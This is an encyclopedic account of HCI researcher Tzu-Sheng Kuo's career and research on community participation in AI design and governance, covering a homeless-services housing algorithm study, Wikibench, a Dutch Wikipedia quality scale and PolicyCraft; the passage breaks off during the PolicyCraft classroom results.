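# Tzu-Sheng Kuo: career and research on community participation in AI design and governance

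## Education, advisers, awards and present position

Tzu-Sheng Kuo (郭子生) is a doctoral researcher in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Kuo studies how people affected by an AI system can help design, test and govern it, and builds software that lets them do so. On a personal website, Kuo calls current AI development "top-down and centralized" and says the aim of the research is to move it towards "community-driven, deliberative, and democratic processes".

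A company or public agency normally chooses the data an AI system learns from, how its success is measured and the rules it follows, and everyone else sees only the finished product. Kuo's projects let affected people take part in those choices. In a 2023 study, frontline workers and unhoused people gave their views on AI in homeless services. Wikibench (2024) lets Wikipedia editors assemble the data for testing AI models on Wikipedia. PolicyCraft (2025) helps a group write its own rules by debating specific cases, and two later systems, Botender and PolicyPad, let groups write the instructions that guide a language model.

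Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use computer systems and designs systems around them. Its main meeting is the annual CHI conference, and researchers treat a paper there as a full publication rather than a draft for a journal. Participatory design, a long-standing approach within HCI, means designing a system together with the people it will affect, who share in the decisions. Researchers have also applied this approach to government software. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025), by the organisers of a CHI workshop, includes public involvement in the scoping, design, adoption and implementation of an algorithm as part of the approach. In scoping, an agency works out what to build, or whether to build anything.

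A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from text and then answers and acts on written instructions, called a prompt. Because prompts are in ordinary language, people who cannot program can still change how the model behaves, and Kuo's most recent systems depend on this.

### Taipei and Stanford

Kuo studied electrical engineering before moving to community participation in AI. Kuo's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree from National Taiwan University (2014–2019) and reports that Kuo graduated summa cum laude, in the top 1 per cent. As an undergraduate, Kuo did research in three laboratories, with overlapping dates. Work in two of them, Homer H. Chen's multimedia group and Yu-Chiang Frank Wang's computer-vision group, led to papers about images. Kuo was first author of *Depth from Gaze* (2018) and one of three joint first authors of a workshop paper on classifying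 land cover.

The third laboratory worked on interfaces, with Bing-Yu Chen and Xing-Dong Yang as advisers. Shan-Yuan Teng led two papers there that Kuo co-authored, PuPoP (2018) and TilePoP (2019), both about props that pop up to give a person in virtual reality something real to touch. Jo-Yu Lo led AutoFritz (2019), which added autocomplete to an on-screen version of the breadboard, the plug-in board used for trying out electronic circuits. None of these papers concerns communities or governance, but Kuo was already organising. Kuo founded a makerspace in the department with two fellow students and in 2017 chaired MakeNTU, a nationwide hardware-building contest that drew more than 800 applicants for 200 places.

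Kuo's master's degree at Stanford (2019–2021) was again in electrical engineering, but the research was in the Stanford HCI Group, with James Landay and Elizabeth Murnane. Two short papers date from 2020. One, with Eric Rawn, used Velcro for acoustic labelling. The other assessed political bias with crowdsourced pairwise comparisons, a method in which many people each compare two items and the researchers combine the answers into a measurement. The second paper looks closer to the doctoral work, since it measures bias using the judgements of people who are not experts. Kuo also helped teach Landay's introductory HCI course and a more advanced one under Danaë Metaxa and Parastoo Abtahi.

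### Advisers and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon

Kuo began the doctorate in 2021 in Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, advised by Ken Holstein and Haiyi Zhu. Holstein works on participatory approaches to AI and is particularly interested in its effects on workers. Zhu had long studied Wikipedia. Zhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists papers on leadership among Wikipedia's editors from 2011 onwards, and joint work from 2018 with Aaron Halfaker, now a researcher at Microsoft. Halfaker was also a co-investigator on Zhu's National Science Foundation grant of $516,000 (2019–2023), which funded research on balancing stakeholders' values in the design of algorithms. Kuo, who was interested in community control of AI, therefore joined a research programme that was already under way.

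Both advisers co-authored all four main papers that Kuo has led since. Kuo's page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists several other repeat co-authors.

Hong Shen, also at Carnegie Mellon, is the earliest of them. Kuo and Shen are joint first authors of the homeless-services study, *Understanding Frontline Workers’ and Unhoused Individuals’ Perspectives on AI* (2023), which they carried out with colleagues. A sequel followed in 2024, with Ningjing Tang as lead author, Kuo third and Shen last. Its method, AI Failure Cards, helps communities understand how an AI system can fail. According to a summary by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, the method also draws out what people already do about such failures and what they would like to do.

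Halfaker worked with Kuo on Wikibench and then led a related case study, *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the observation that "vandalism" and "article quality" are subjective concepts that Wikipedia's editors develop and formalise together. An AI model that flags vandalism has to apply the editors' concept, so the study examines how the community develops meaning as well as how to align the model's behaviour.

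In *Short Bio* in April 2024, Kuo named Pittsburgh residents and Wikipedia groups as the communities involved in the research, and described its subject as AI "design and evaluation". By December 2025, Kuo's website also listed governance. The change coincided with a partnership with Quan Ze Chen and Amy X. Zhang, who leads the Social Futures Lab at the University of Washington. Both co-authored PolicyCraft and Botender, which Kuo led, and PolicyPad, which Zhang's Washington colleague K. J. Kevin Feng led with Kuo as second author. Zhu is a co-author on PolicyCraft and Botender but not PolicyPad.

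Kuo has had a smaller part in research on gig work (paid jobs that workers pick up one at a time through an app), as a middle author on two papers. Jane Hsieh, another of Zhu's doctoral students and a co-author of PolicyCraft, led Gig2Gether (2025), a system for gig workers to share data about their work. Sander de Jong led a 2026 paper on how people perceive gig workers' vulnerabilities.

### Awards and grants

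The table puts together the honours that Kuo, Zhu and the awarding bodies have published.

| Year | Honour | Work or awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Irving T. Ho Memorial Scholarship | Undergraduate years |
| 2018 | Chien Shih-Liang Memorial Scholarship; Phi Tau Phi honour society | Undergraduate years |
| 2019 | Best Paper Honorable Mention, CHI | AutoFritz |
| 2019 | Best Paper Honorable Mention, UIST (interface technology) | TilePoP |
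| 2020 | Best Poster Award, HCOMP (human computation) | Political-bias poster |
| 2021 | Outstanding course assistant award | Stanford |
| 2022 | MLCommons Hero Award | MLCommons |
| 2023 | Best Paper Award, CHI | Homeless-services study |
| 2023 | CASMI PhD Fellowship | Northwestern University |
| 2023 | GSSA Fellowship | Taiwanese government |
| 2024 | ML and Systems Rising Star | MLCommons |
| 2025 | K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship | Carnegie Mellon |
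| 2025 | Best Paper Honorable Mention, CHI | Gig2Gether |

The 2023 award reflects Kuo's own research more than the other paper prizes do. According to Kuo, it goes to the top 1 per cent of papers, while honourable mentions go to the top 5 per cent. Other people led all three papers that received honourable mentions.

The fellowships come from two quite different organisations. CASMI, the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence, is a collaboration between Northwestern and the Digital Safety Research Institute of UL Research Institutes. It aims to build a "robust safety science", according to Northwestern University's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and in 2023 it gave $2.2 million to eight new projects at seven institutions. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for machine-learning benchmarks, runs the Rising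 Stars programme for junior researchers. In 2024 it chose 41 people from more than 170 applicants (MLCommons, 2024). Most of them worked on chips, compilers and the efficiency of large models, so Kuo was an unusual choice.

Carnegie Mellon's internal K&L Gates fellowship is the closest match to Kuo's subject. A $10 million gift funds the fellowship, which supports up to three doctoral students a year who work on the ethics of computing. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship Recipients Announced* (2025), nominations came from five of the university's schools and colleges, and the other two fellows were Veronica Muriga and Wesley Hanwen Deng.

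The curriculum vitae on Kuo's site in 2026 omits several of these, including the Rising Star and K&L Gates honours, which both appear on the site's front page. It lists no publication later than 2024.

Kuo is named on one grant, $40,000 for 2024–2025 from the Block Center for Technology and Society at Carnegie Mellon, for a project on letting communities drive the evaluation of AI systems that affect them. Kuo gives the role as co-principal investigator with Holstein, Zhu and Tongshuang Wu, a co-author of Wikibench, while Zhu names Holstein as the principal investigator. The grant is seed money, and the center describes its portfolio in *Block Seed Fund Awards* as early-stage applied research that should yield insights for public policy.

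### Workshops on data and on governance

Kuo has helped organise four workshops on open research questions. Workshops in computing are usually one-day meetings attached to a large conference. Kuo's first two grew out of data-centric machine learning. In most machine-learning competitions, entrants try to build the best model for a fixed dataset. Data-centric researchers instead study how to choose, clean or extend the data so that a given model performs better, because they think poor data often limits a system more than a poor model does.

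DataPerf is a set of benchmarks for that kind of work. Kuo was one of 13 organisers of the DataPerf workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. The benchmark paper, led by Mark Mazumder, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 with Kuo as one of its 47 authors. Its last author, Vijay Janapa Reddi, is also on the steering committee of the MLCommons Rising Stars programme. A second workshop, Data-Centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR), followed at ICML 2023 with 16 organisers. Kuo also co-wrote a preprint, led by Luis Oala, on the field's past, present and future.

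Each of these lists so many names that it is hard to tell what Kuo contributed. Their connection with the doctoral research is clearer. If data determines what an AI system learns and which answers count as right in testing, then choosing who assembles the data is a decision about power as well as quality. Wikibench addresses this issue for Wikipedia. Kuo returned to the same community in 2025 as one of six organisers of WikiNLP, a workshop on natural language processing for Wikipedia at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

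The fourth workshop, Sociotechnical AI Governance, took place in Yokohama on 27 April 2025 as part of CHI. Its organisers described it on the STAIG website as the first CHI workshop on the subject. Feng and Rock Yuren Pang led it, and Kuo was third of the nine organisers. Policy documents often leave the word "sociotechnical" vague, but Chen and Metcalf (2026), in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, define the perspective as "viewing society and technology together as one coherent system". For example, a safety test that a company runs before releasing a model is technical, but its effect depends on who sees the result and whether that person has the authority to stop the release.

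In their workshop proposal, *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, Feng, Pang and colleagues noted that earlier research had drawn up agendas for governing the technical parts of AI, such as data, algorithms and computing power. Many scholars had also called for attention to the social side, but the organisers believed nobody had yet turned those calls into a concrete research agenda. They thought the CHI community was well placed to do it because HCI has a long history of studying people and systems together.

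They proposed four challenges, adapted from earlier work by Dean and colleagues. "Anticipating" covers how researchers can spot the most important risks and decide which ones governance should address first. "Identifying" covers where to direct effort and who should lead it in a given context, including how to ensure that participants are varied. "Designing" covers the processes and interactive tools for putting governance into practice, which must be feasible for real organisations to use. "Evaluating" covers how to tell whether a governance measure has worked, in the short and long term, in the setting where people use it.

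In the proposal, the organisers ask what role HCI researchers should play in shaping governance, but they do not answer the question. Their call for papers invited studies of what stakeholders need from AI governance, new tools for governing together, case studies, and methods for evaluating governance measures in practice. They also wanted HCI researchers to work with lawyers, social scientists and policy experts who do not normally attend CHI. Attendees would draft a shared agenda and build a public repository of goals, resources and research questions, with an online meeting three months later to finish it. PolicyCraft and Botender clearly fall under "designing", and it seems fair to read the proposal partly as a framework in which the organisers could place their own research.

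The proposal was for a small meeting of about 30 people in the room and 15 online, and evidence of its influence is modest so far. Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025), in *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, a paper for the workshop, identified where strands of sociotechnical AI research converge and diverge. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of how far US state policy and HCI research align, cites the proposal. A citation shows that other researchers have noticed the agenda, but not that a government or company has acted on it.

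Kuo also served as a co-chair of student volunteers for CHI in 2025 and 2026.

### Present position

In December 2025 Kuo was a fifth-year doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Zhu listed Kuo as a current student in June 2026. By then Botender had appeared at CHI 2026.

As of late September 2026, Kuo was still a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, in what would be the sixth year of the degree. The latest dated evidence is the *Ken Holstein* page at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where Holstein now teaches. On 22 September 2026 it listed Kuo under "Current PhD students", with Carnegie Mellon in brackets. The list appears to be well maintained, since it already showed five of Holstein's other students who finished in 2026 as alumni, with their next jobs, and other entries had changed since the version of 16 August.

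## Studies with people in homeless services and with Wikipedia editors

The first two of the four main papers Kuo has led deal with AI already in use. In one, the people who criticised a housing algorithm had to persuade somebody else to act. In the other, Wikipedia editors who built test data helped decide what counts as a good result, but this did not give them the power to withdraw a model that failed.

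### An algorithm that ranks people for housing

Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services*, studied a US county where the homes that became available could serve fewer than half of the people who needed one. The county had used a questionnaire to decide who got housing first. It took a long time, the answers were not always reliable, and some questions were very personal, such as whether the applicant had exchanged sex for money. Officials feared that these questions would retraumatise people, so they worked with outside researchers on a model that uses government records instead. Kuo, Shen and colleagues give the model a pseudonym, the Housing Allocation Algorithm (HAA), and don't name the county, but they cite reports by Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, on its own housing assessment.

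An assessment starts when someone contacts the county's office or meets an outreach worker. The worker asks a few questions about eligibility and then runs HAA, which pulls the person's records from the county's data warehouse. The model estimates how likely three things are if the person stays homeless for the next 12 months: more than four emergency-room visits, at least one mental health hospital stay on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), and at least one jail booking. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and the worker uses the score to place the person on a waiting list. If the county has held data on someone for less than 90 days, or the worker thinks the score is wrong, a questionnaire version can be used instead.

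The county had published all this, but in long technical reports. The researchers turned the reports into comics, using a method called comicboarding, in which participants help complete an unfinished comic strip. It works well with people who find reading difficult or have little practice at brainstorming. They made eight strips, on the problem, task, data, model, training, testing, deployment and feedback. In each, the opening panels led a gender-neutral character up to a design choice, followed by an empty panel where the researcher asked what the participant would do. For the strip about the model, for example, the question was how a computer might measure someone's risk of harm. The researcher then shared a few anonymous answers from earlier participants before revealing the final panel, which showed what the county had chosen.

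Twenty-one people took part: four county workers who ran HAA every day, five staff from non-profit services, and 12 people with experience of homelessness, five of whom were homeless at the time. Each had an individual session, lasting 108 minutes on average. The researchers avoided group sessions because unhoused people might not speak freely in front of others. Through the character in the comics, they could discuss a painful subject without talking about their own lives.

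### What participants objected to

Some participants rejected the idea of ranking people for housing. Others accepted that a shortage requires a queue but thought HAA put people in the wrong order. All three events HAA predicts cost public agencies money, and one service provider suspected that the county was measuring "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people.

Many objections concerned proxies, which are recorded events that stand in for something harder to measure. HAA treats emergency-room visits as a sign of vulnerability, but county workers said some people go there to get out of the cold. Conversely, one worker said that someone who goes every week may move into a tent and stop going, so the records show fewer visits just as the person's health is probably getting worse.

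Participants also identified people whose records would be missing. One man had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. Free clinics and medical outreach teams do not keep track of medical records, and young adults who have just become homeless may have no file. A service provider argued that a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street could be in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, but would score close to zero.

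Participants disagreed about HAA's omission of race. One provider asked how the county could call the tool equitable when Black people face discrimination every day, but a currently unhoused African-American participant objected that "everybody has their battles".

The county workers complained that they had to deliver scores they could not explain. One said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Workers could run the questionnaire version when a score looked wrong, but the county discouraged it. One worker had to push hard to get help for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored only three. Participants wanted workers to have the training and authority to overrule the model, and they wanted written accounts of people's lives to count alongside the numbers. They also wanted regular feedback sessions, which the county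 had held for the old questionnaire. Several thought the data would be more useful for connecting people with services, or for sparing them from repeating their stories.

The 21 interviews, all in one county, show that people without AI expertise can say useful things about HAA, which there had been considerable doubt about within the county. A few good examples are enough to show this. One is the point about free clinics, which is specific and which the county could check against its own records. The interviews cannot show how often HAA ranks people wrongly. For that, researchers would need to know what happened later to people with different scores.

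The evidence for the comics themselves is weaker because the study did not compare them with ordinary interviews. Kuo and colleagues call for controlled evaluations. Hearing other people's answers may also have nudged participants towards agreement. The researchers found unhoused participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed many people who avoid services, the same gap participants saw in HAA's data.

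### AI Failure Cards

Complaints about HAA continued, and after it had been running for more than three years, representatives of the local homeless community approached two of the researchers about its failures. *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the project that followed. Two local service providers, Calla Kainaroi and Jeremy Northup, helped design the project and are co-authors.

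Kainaroi and Northup collected 45 cases in which people believed HAA had harmed someone. The team sorted the cases into seven kinds of failure, including misleading proxies, training data that does not match the people the model later scores, and the lack of a way to challenge a result. The team then wrote a fictional story for each kind and drew it as a four-panel comic. In one comic, Charlie avoids mental health services after bad experiences in institutions, so HAA has no hospital stay to count and gives Charlie a lower score. A second set of cards explains how HAA works, and a third lists possible remedies.

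The team showed the cards to 22 people: 11 with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Most took part in workshops with others from their own group. Participants quickly recognised the stories. One man, whose records had stayed in the county he came from, blamed his own assessment on the flaw the card described.

Workers were already finding ways around HAA. One had stopped asking people directly whether they were victims of domestic violence, because people often said no and only later recognised that they had been abused. Others questioned doubtful scores at the county's regular case conferences, and a small group had written its own assessment sheet.

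Participants also suggested changes to the system, such as counting visits from street medical teams in the same way as hospital visits, and asking the county to check on applicants instead of waiting for them to call. They thought outreach workers should have a clear way to show that someone with a low score is in danger. The policy advocates wanted regular audits, and impact assessments before an agency buys a system. Some participants thought the money should go to shelters and staff instead. The discussions also revealed obstacles. Hospitals rarely share data, and one unhoused participant's caseworker already had too many clients.

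The workarounds are the most valuable result because they show what people do now, not only what they would like. The proposals are not fully independent of earlier work, since the team drew its remedy cards partly from the 2023 interviews. Tang and colleagues report that the cards improved people's understanding, based on the workshop discussions, but they did not test anyone before and after.

Hong Shen also demonstrates the cards in lectures and workshops, including for social work students at the University of Pittsburgh, according to the Block Center's undated article *CommunityAI*. The project has also expanded to other states with money from the National Science Foundation. A mental health charity in New Jersey worked with Shen's team on PeerCoPilot, a chatbot that helps the charity's support workers make plans with clients and check which benefits those clients can claim.

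*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), a study with policymakers, cites the cards. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) cites the 2023 interviews and examines how frontline workers manage conflicting aims when they collect data about clients. These citations are not evidence that the county changed HAA.

### Why test data contains a judgement

During the comics study, a county worker asked about claims that a model performs better: "Whose version of better is that?" In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Halfaker and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about the data that developers use for testing.

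Developers test a model that sorts things into categories by counting how often its answers match a set of existing answers, called the "ground truth". That name suits labels for whether a photograph contains a cat better than labels for "toxic comment" or "damaging edit", where somebody first has to decide what counts. Paid annotators, for example, have labelled harmless phrases in African American English as toxic. A model that makes the same mistake will score well against their labels but flag ordinary posts in a community that speaks that way.

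Records of past behaviour may not solve this problem. Wikipedia's editors often revert, or undo, one another's changes, and a developer could treat every reverted edit as a bad one. But editors revert for many reasons, and what they did may differ from what they think they should have done.

Wikipedia volunteers rely on models to find vandalism. ORES, a system that hosts such models, scores edits so that people can check the suspicious ones first. By an earlier estimate, reviewing every edit across all languages would take 483 hours a day without a model and about a tenth of that with one. The labels for these models came from Wikilabels, a separate website where a single editor judged each edit and had nowhere to discuss it. Before designing a replacement, the researchers consulted eight experienced Wikipedians, who wanted labelling to fit into their existing work, follow their own customs,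 allow debate and be visible to everyone.

### How editors select, label and discuss

Wikibench adds a small panel to the page where an editor compares an article before and after a change. Volunteers who patrol for vandalism already read these pages, so they can select an edit for the dataset while they work. They then label whether the edit damages the article and whether its author acted in good faith. They can also mark a label as low confidence and add a note.

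Wikibench gives each edit its own page, which holds individual labels and a primary label. Only the person who gave an individual label can change it. The primary label represents the group's shared view. It starts as the first person's choice, and anyone can then change it, just as anyone can edit an article. Wikibench does not set it by majority vote, because under Wikipedia's rules polling is no substitute for discussion. If an editor's new individual label conflicts with the primary one, a message invites the editor to discuss it. When somebody changes the primary label, Wikibench notifies the people who labelled the edit earlier.

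A central page lists the whole dataset and can sort the most disputed edits to the top. Wikibench scores each confident "damaging" or "not damaging" label as plus or minus 1 and each unsure one as plus or minus 0.5, then ranks edits by the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how spread out they are. Complete agreement gives zero, and an even split between confident editors gives a high value.

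One dispute began with an edit that added links to an article that already had too many. One participant labelled the edit damaging and another labelled it not damaging, and their disagreement drew in four more participants from the central page. One thought the extra links made the text harder to read, in a section that was already about 80 per cent links. Another agreed there were too many links but did not think this really damaged the article. In a discussion on the edit's own talk page, the participants soon realised they had no shared idea of what "damaging" meant.

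After an argument about a few links, one participant took the question to the talk page for the whole project. The researchers had originally defined the label only as showing whether an edit caused damage. The participants replaced this with a definition for every later label, under which people compare the article before and after the edit and ignore any better change the editor could have made. An edit that makes the article neither better nor worse counts as not damaging. The participants also made good faith the default unless there is a concrete reason to suspect otherwise.

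Participants did not resolve other disagreements, such as one over an edit that had split a link in two. Some confidently called the edit damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others were just as confident that it read better and that the guideline was optional. An ordinary dataset would keep only one answer, but Wikibench also keeps the individual labels, so anyone who uses the data can see the disagreement.

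### A week on English Wikipedia

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. The researchers asked each editor for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and every participant gave more labels than that. Of the edits added to the dataset while everyone was active, 79 per cent received labels from at least two people, compared with 57 per cent over the whole study.

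Most edits with several labels showed high confidence and little disagreement. Where people disagreed and were unsure, Kuo and colleagues think the edit was probably ambiguous. Where they disagreed confidently, as with the split link, a real difference of opinion is more likely. Discussion sometimes settled a case by bringing in knowledge that one person lacked. One participant could not see why adding a picture of a coffee product counted as damaging until an editor in Singapore explained in a note that the company logo made it a copyright violation. Another participant worried that newer editors might follow well-known ones, since everybody can see who gave which label.

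To check whether the primary labels reflected a wider consensus, the researchers compared them with older labels from Wikilabels on 90 edits. The two sources differed on 33. Five other editors, who had not seen either set of labels, then discussed those 33 edits on an ordinary Wikipedia page, and their conclusions agreed with Wikibench more often than with Wikilabels. This is encouraging, but the five had volunteered for the same project and also reached their answers by discussion, so the check may favour Wikibench's method over a single person's first impression.

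The researchers then used the dataset to compare ORES with Revert-Risk, a newer model that the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, developed to replace it. ORES was trained on editors' labels and Revert-Risk on past reverts. The researchers measured each model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen damaging edit a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The Foundation had ranked Revert-Risk higher in its own documentation, where it used reverts as the right answers.

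One case shows how both rankings can be right. An editor removed some vandalism, and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert-Risk flagged the editor's repair, and somebody did revert it. The prediction was correct, but a patroller who relied on it would have acted against the editor instead of the vandal.

The gap between the two scores is weak evidence on its own. It depends on the judgement of 12 editors, and some of the test edits may also have been in ORES's training data, because the dataset included the 90 edits from Wikilabels. The comparison also used only the primary labels, which leaves out the record of disagreement that makes Wikibench unusual.

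The participants wrote a statement for the dataset warning that it was not a representative sample of edits, because it contained far too many damaging ones. The code and data are public, but the participants said that nobody should use the dataset on Wikipedia outside the research project without first getting a strong consensus.

### A quality scale for Dutch Wikipedia

Wikibench's participants changed a definition while labelling. Halfaker and colleagues describe a longer case, in which a community and a model changed each other over more than a year. Their study was published after Wikibench, but most of the work took place before it, so it is not an example of Wikibench spreading.

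In 2019, some Dutch Wikipedians wanted a model that could rate the quality of articles, as English Wikipedia already had. The model had nothing to learn from, because the Dutch community had names for its worst and best articles but no agreed levels in between. It had discussed the matter since 2004 and did not want to copy the English scale. The developers therefore started with a deliberately rough scale from A to E, in which the middle grade depended mainly on an article's length. They trained a model on this scale and asked editors to comment on the model's ratings of 100 articles.

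The editors' complaints led to a second version of the scale, which required at least one source for anything above the lowest grade. Three people then labelled each of 100 articles, and they did not all agree on 56 of them. Some had applied the sourcing rule very strictly, giving low grades to good articles with old-fashioned references. After discussing this, the editors relaxed the rule and moved it up a grade. The developers trained a third model on 160 articles. It matched the labels 80.8 per cent of the time, and the community agreed to test it.

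Ciell Brusse, a Dutch Wikipedia administrator and co-author, also set up a page where editors could report odd ratings at any time. Its name came from a Dutch expression that describes things that do not belong as strange ducks. Each week Brusse discussed the reports with editors and took a summary to the developers. If the model had misapplied the guideline, the developers fixed the model. If it had followed a bad guideline, both the guideline and the model needed to change. Sometimes the rating and the guideline were both sound, and the discussion changed the editors' minds.

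Halfaker and colleagues call this the collective meaning cycle. A community's shared ideas shape its written rules, and the rules shape a model, but people also revise their ideas when they see what the model does. The Dutch editors had no finished standard of quality to give developers, and they worked one out partly by objecting to the model's mistakes. This challenges a common view of AI alignment, that developers find out what people value and then make a model conform to it.

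This is a single case, reported by people who took part in it, and it did not begin as research. Brusse's coaching may have mattered as much as the model. Still, the community had failed to agree on a scale for more than 15 years, so it is plausible that having specific ratings to argue about helped.

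## How PolicyCraft helps a group write rules from concrete cases

Wikipedia's editors worked out what counted as "damaging" by arguing about particular edits. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to community policies, the written rules about what members of a group may or may not do. Members draft these rules themselves in a web application, also called PolicyCraft.

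Groups often let whoever is in charge write the rules, which members may then reject. In 2023, volunteer moderators on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went on strike over a rule about AI-generated posts that the company had enforced without first telling them.

Even when everyone is invited to take part, a short general rule can hide what people disagree about. For example, a class might debate a rule that students may "freely" use AI for programming, and one student might object. The student may accept the same limits as everyone else and object only to the word "freely", in which case a better sentence would end the argument. Or the student may think that handing in code you can't explain is cheating, while others see nothing wrong with it, a disagreement that no rewording would resolve. If the class discusses only the rule, they cannot tell which of these arguments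 they are having.

### Why cases help

A case is a concrete scenario that people use to test or discuss a general rule. Members can ask whether the rule as written allows the case and, separately, whether it should be allowed.

People already think about rules from concrete cases, but not very systematically. They propose a rule with one incident in mind, do not always check how it would work in other cases, and often never tell the group about the incident. Kuo and colleagues use the term "case-grounded deliberation" for writing and revising rules by discussing and voting on cases that everyone can see.

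*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) relates this to reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning that the political philosopher John Rawls proposed. A person starts with judgements about what is right and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person can revise either one, and keeps adjusting until the principles and judgements agree. According to the paper, the most useful cases are often those where people's judgements conflict with the current principles or with one another.

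PolicyCraft matches only part of Rawls's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version, which fits principles to a person's initial judgements with only minor changes, from the wide version that Rawls endorsed. In the wide version, a person also considers rival principles and background theories, and may abandon a firm judgement because of them. PolicyCraft is closer to the narrow version because, although members can change their minds during a discussion, the software only suggests changing the rule when it doesn't fit the majority's judgement.

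Rawls's early account was also about one person thinking alone. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that philosophers should take judgements about cases from the public, but work out the principles and reconcile them with those judgements themselves. One reason to consult the public is that a philosopher's reaction to a case may just repeat a principle the philosopher already holds. PolicyCraft guards against a similar problem by asking members to judge a case regardless of the current rules. But it also has them write the rules, which is more than Baderin would ask of the public. That seems reasonable for a class or an online forum, which needs a few workable rules rather than a theory of justice.

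Baderin also argues that political agreement often depends on leaving deeper divisions unstated, and that reflective equilibrium exposes them. This point is more awkward for PolicyCraft, which assumes that a group will agree more once it knows where it disagrees.

### From a first draft to a vote

Kuo and colleagues based their design goals for PolicyCraft on earlier research and checked them in interviews with six people who had written community rules, including senior moderators from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. An organiser starts by entering a few seed rules and cases so that the group has something to work from. One seed rule in the researchers' own test was "Students may freely use AI for coding assignments with appropriate attribution."

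It came with two cases. Mark gives an AI tool the requirements for his project, gets back a working program and submits it under his own name. Priya also copies AI-written code, but she adds a comment saying that an AI assistant helped. When the instructor asks what the code is for, she cannot explain it.

Each case is labeled "allowed", "disallowed" or "ambiguous" under the current rule. Mark's case is labeled "disallowed" because he gave no credit, and Priya's is labeled "allowed" because she did. A label reflects someone's interpretation of the rule's text, so anyone who interprets the rule differently can change the label.

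Members also vote on whether each case should be allowed, regardless of what the current rule implies, and they can vote "unsure". Anyone who adds a case and votes to allow or disallow it must give a reason. Members see other people's votes only after casting their own. Nobody can edit a case once it is posted, so all votes on it refer to the same facts.

Suppose most of the class votes that Priya's conduct should not be allowed. The majority vote conflicts with the label, so a yellow alert appears on the case, suggesting that the rule may need editing. If the label were "ambiguous" and most people agreed on what should happen, the alert would suggest clarifying the rule instead. No alert appears when most people are unsure, because the group has not yet decided what it wants the rule to do.

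Any member can then rewrite the rule, as on Wikipedia, and others can see the full history and undo changes. Before submitting a change, the member has to review the labels on all the rule's cases, because a fix for one case can easily cause a problem in another. For example, a ban on all AI-written code would deal with Priya's case, but it would also catch a student who had checked and understood every line. The software relies on people to review the labels, and a careless label can hide a conflict or create a false one.

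Members can also propose new rules, but a rule needs at least one case to reach the final stage. At that point, editing stops and members vote anonymously for or against each rule. They can also give a public reason for their vote.

For example, one rule from the test allowed AI for brainstorming project ideas as long as the ideas "ultimately come from students themselves". A student added a case that this wording seemed to forbid but that the student thought should be allowed. Others voted the same way, the alert appeared, and somebody revised the rule. After more rounds of editing, it won majority support.

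### Two classes write rules about AI

The researchers tested PolicyCraft over three days in two university courses on how people interact with technology. The 68 students were deciding how their own classes could use generative AI. Within each class, the researchers randomly assigned students to use either PolicyCraft or a baseline version without the case features and their AI assistants. Baseline students could still write, edit and discuss rules, and mention cases in their discussions. Both groups started from the same three rules.

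Students first used their system for 45 minutes in class. Before the next session, they had to use it in three more periods and take at least seven actions in each, including creating or editing a rule. The instructors graded them on participation, not on what they wrote. At the next session, each group voted on its own rules.

| | Class 1, baseline | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, baseline | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
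|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Mean vote entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Kuo and colleagues counted a rule as having majority support only if the votes for it minus the votes against it exceeded half the number of people in the group. If everyone votes, this takes more than three quarters of the votes, so a rule that won by 15 to 5 in a group of 20 would fail. Some of the baseline rules that count as failures may therefore have had more supporters than opponents.

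Entropy, a measure from information theory, shows how evenly a vote splits. If u is the share of votes for a rule and d the share against, then:

H = −(u log₂ u + d log₂ d)

Higher entropy means less agreement, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. In Class 1, the PolicyCraft group voted 18 to 1 for a rule that let students use AI to understand course material but not copy from it. Here u is 18/19 and d is 1/19, so the two terms are about 0.074 and 0.224, and the entropy is about 0.30. The same group voted 13 to 4 against a rule that would have required students to submit a link to their ChatGPT conversations even if they had only used it to brainstorm. The entropy of that vote is about 0.49 plus 0.30, or 0.79.

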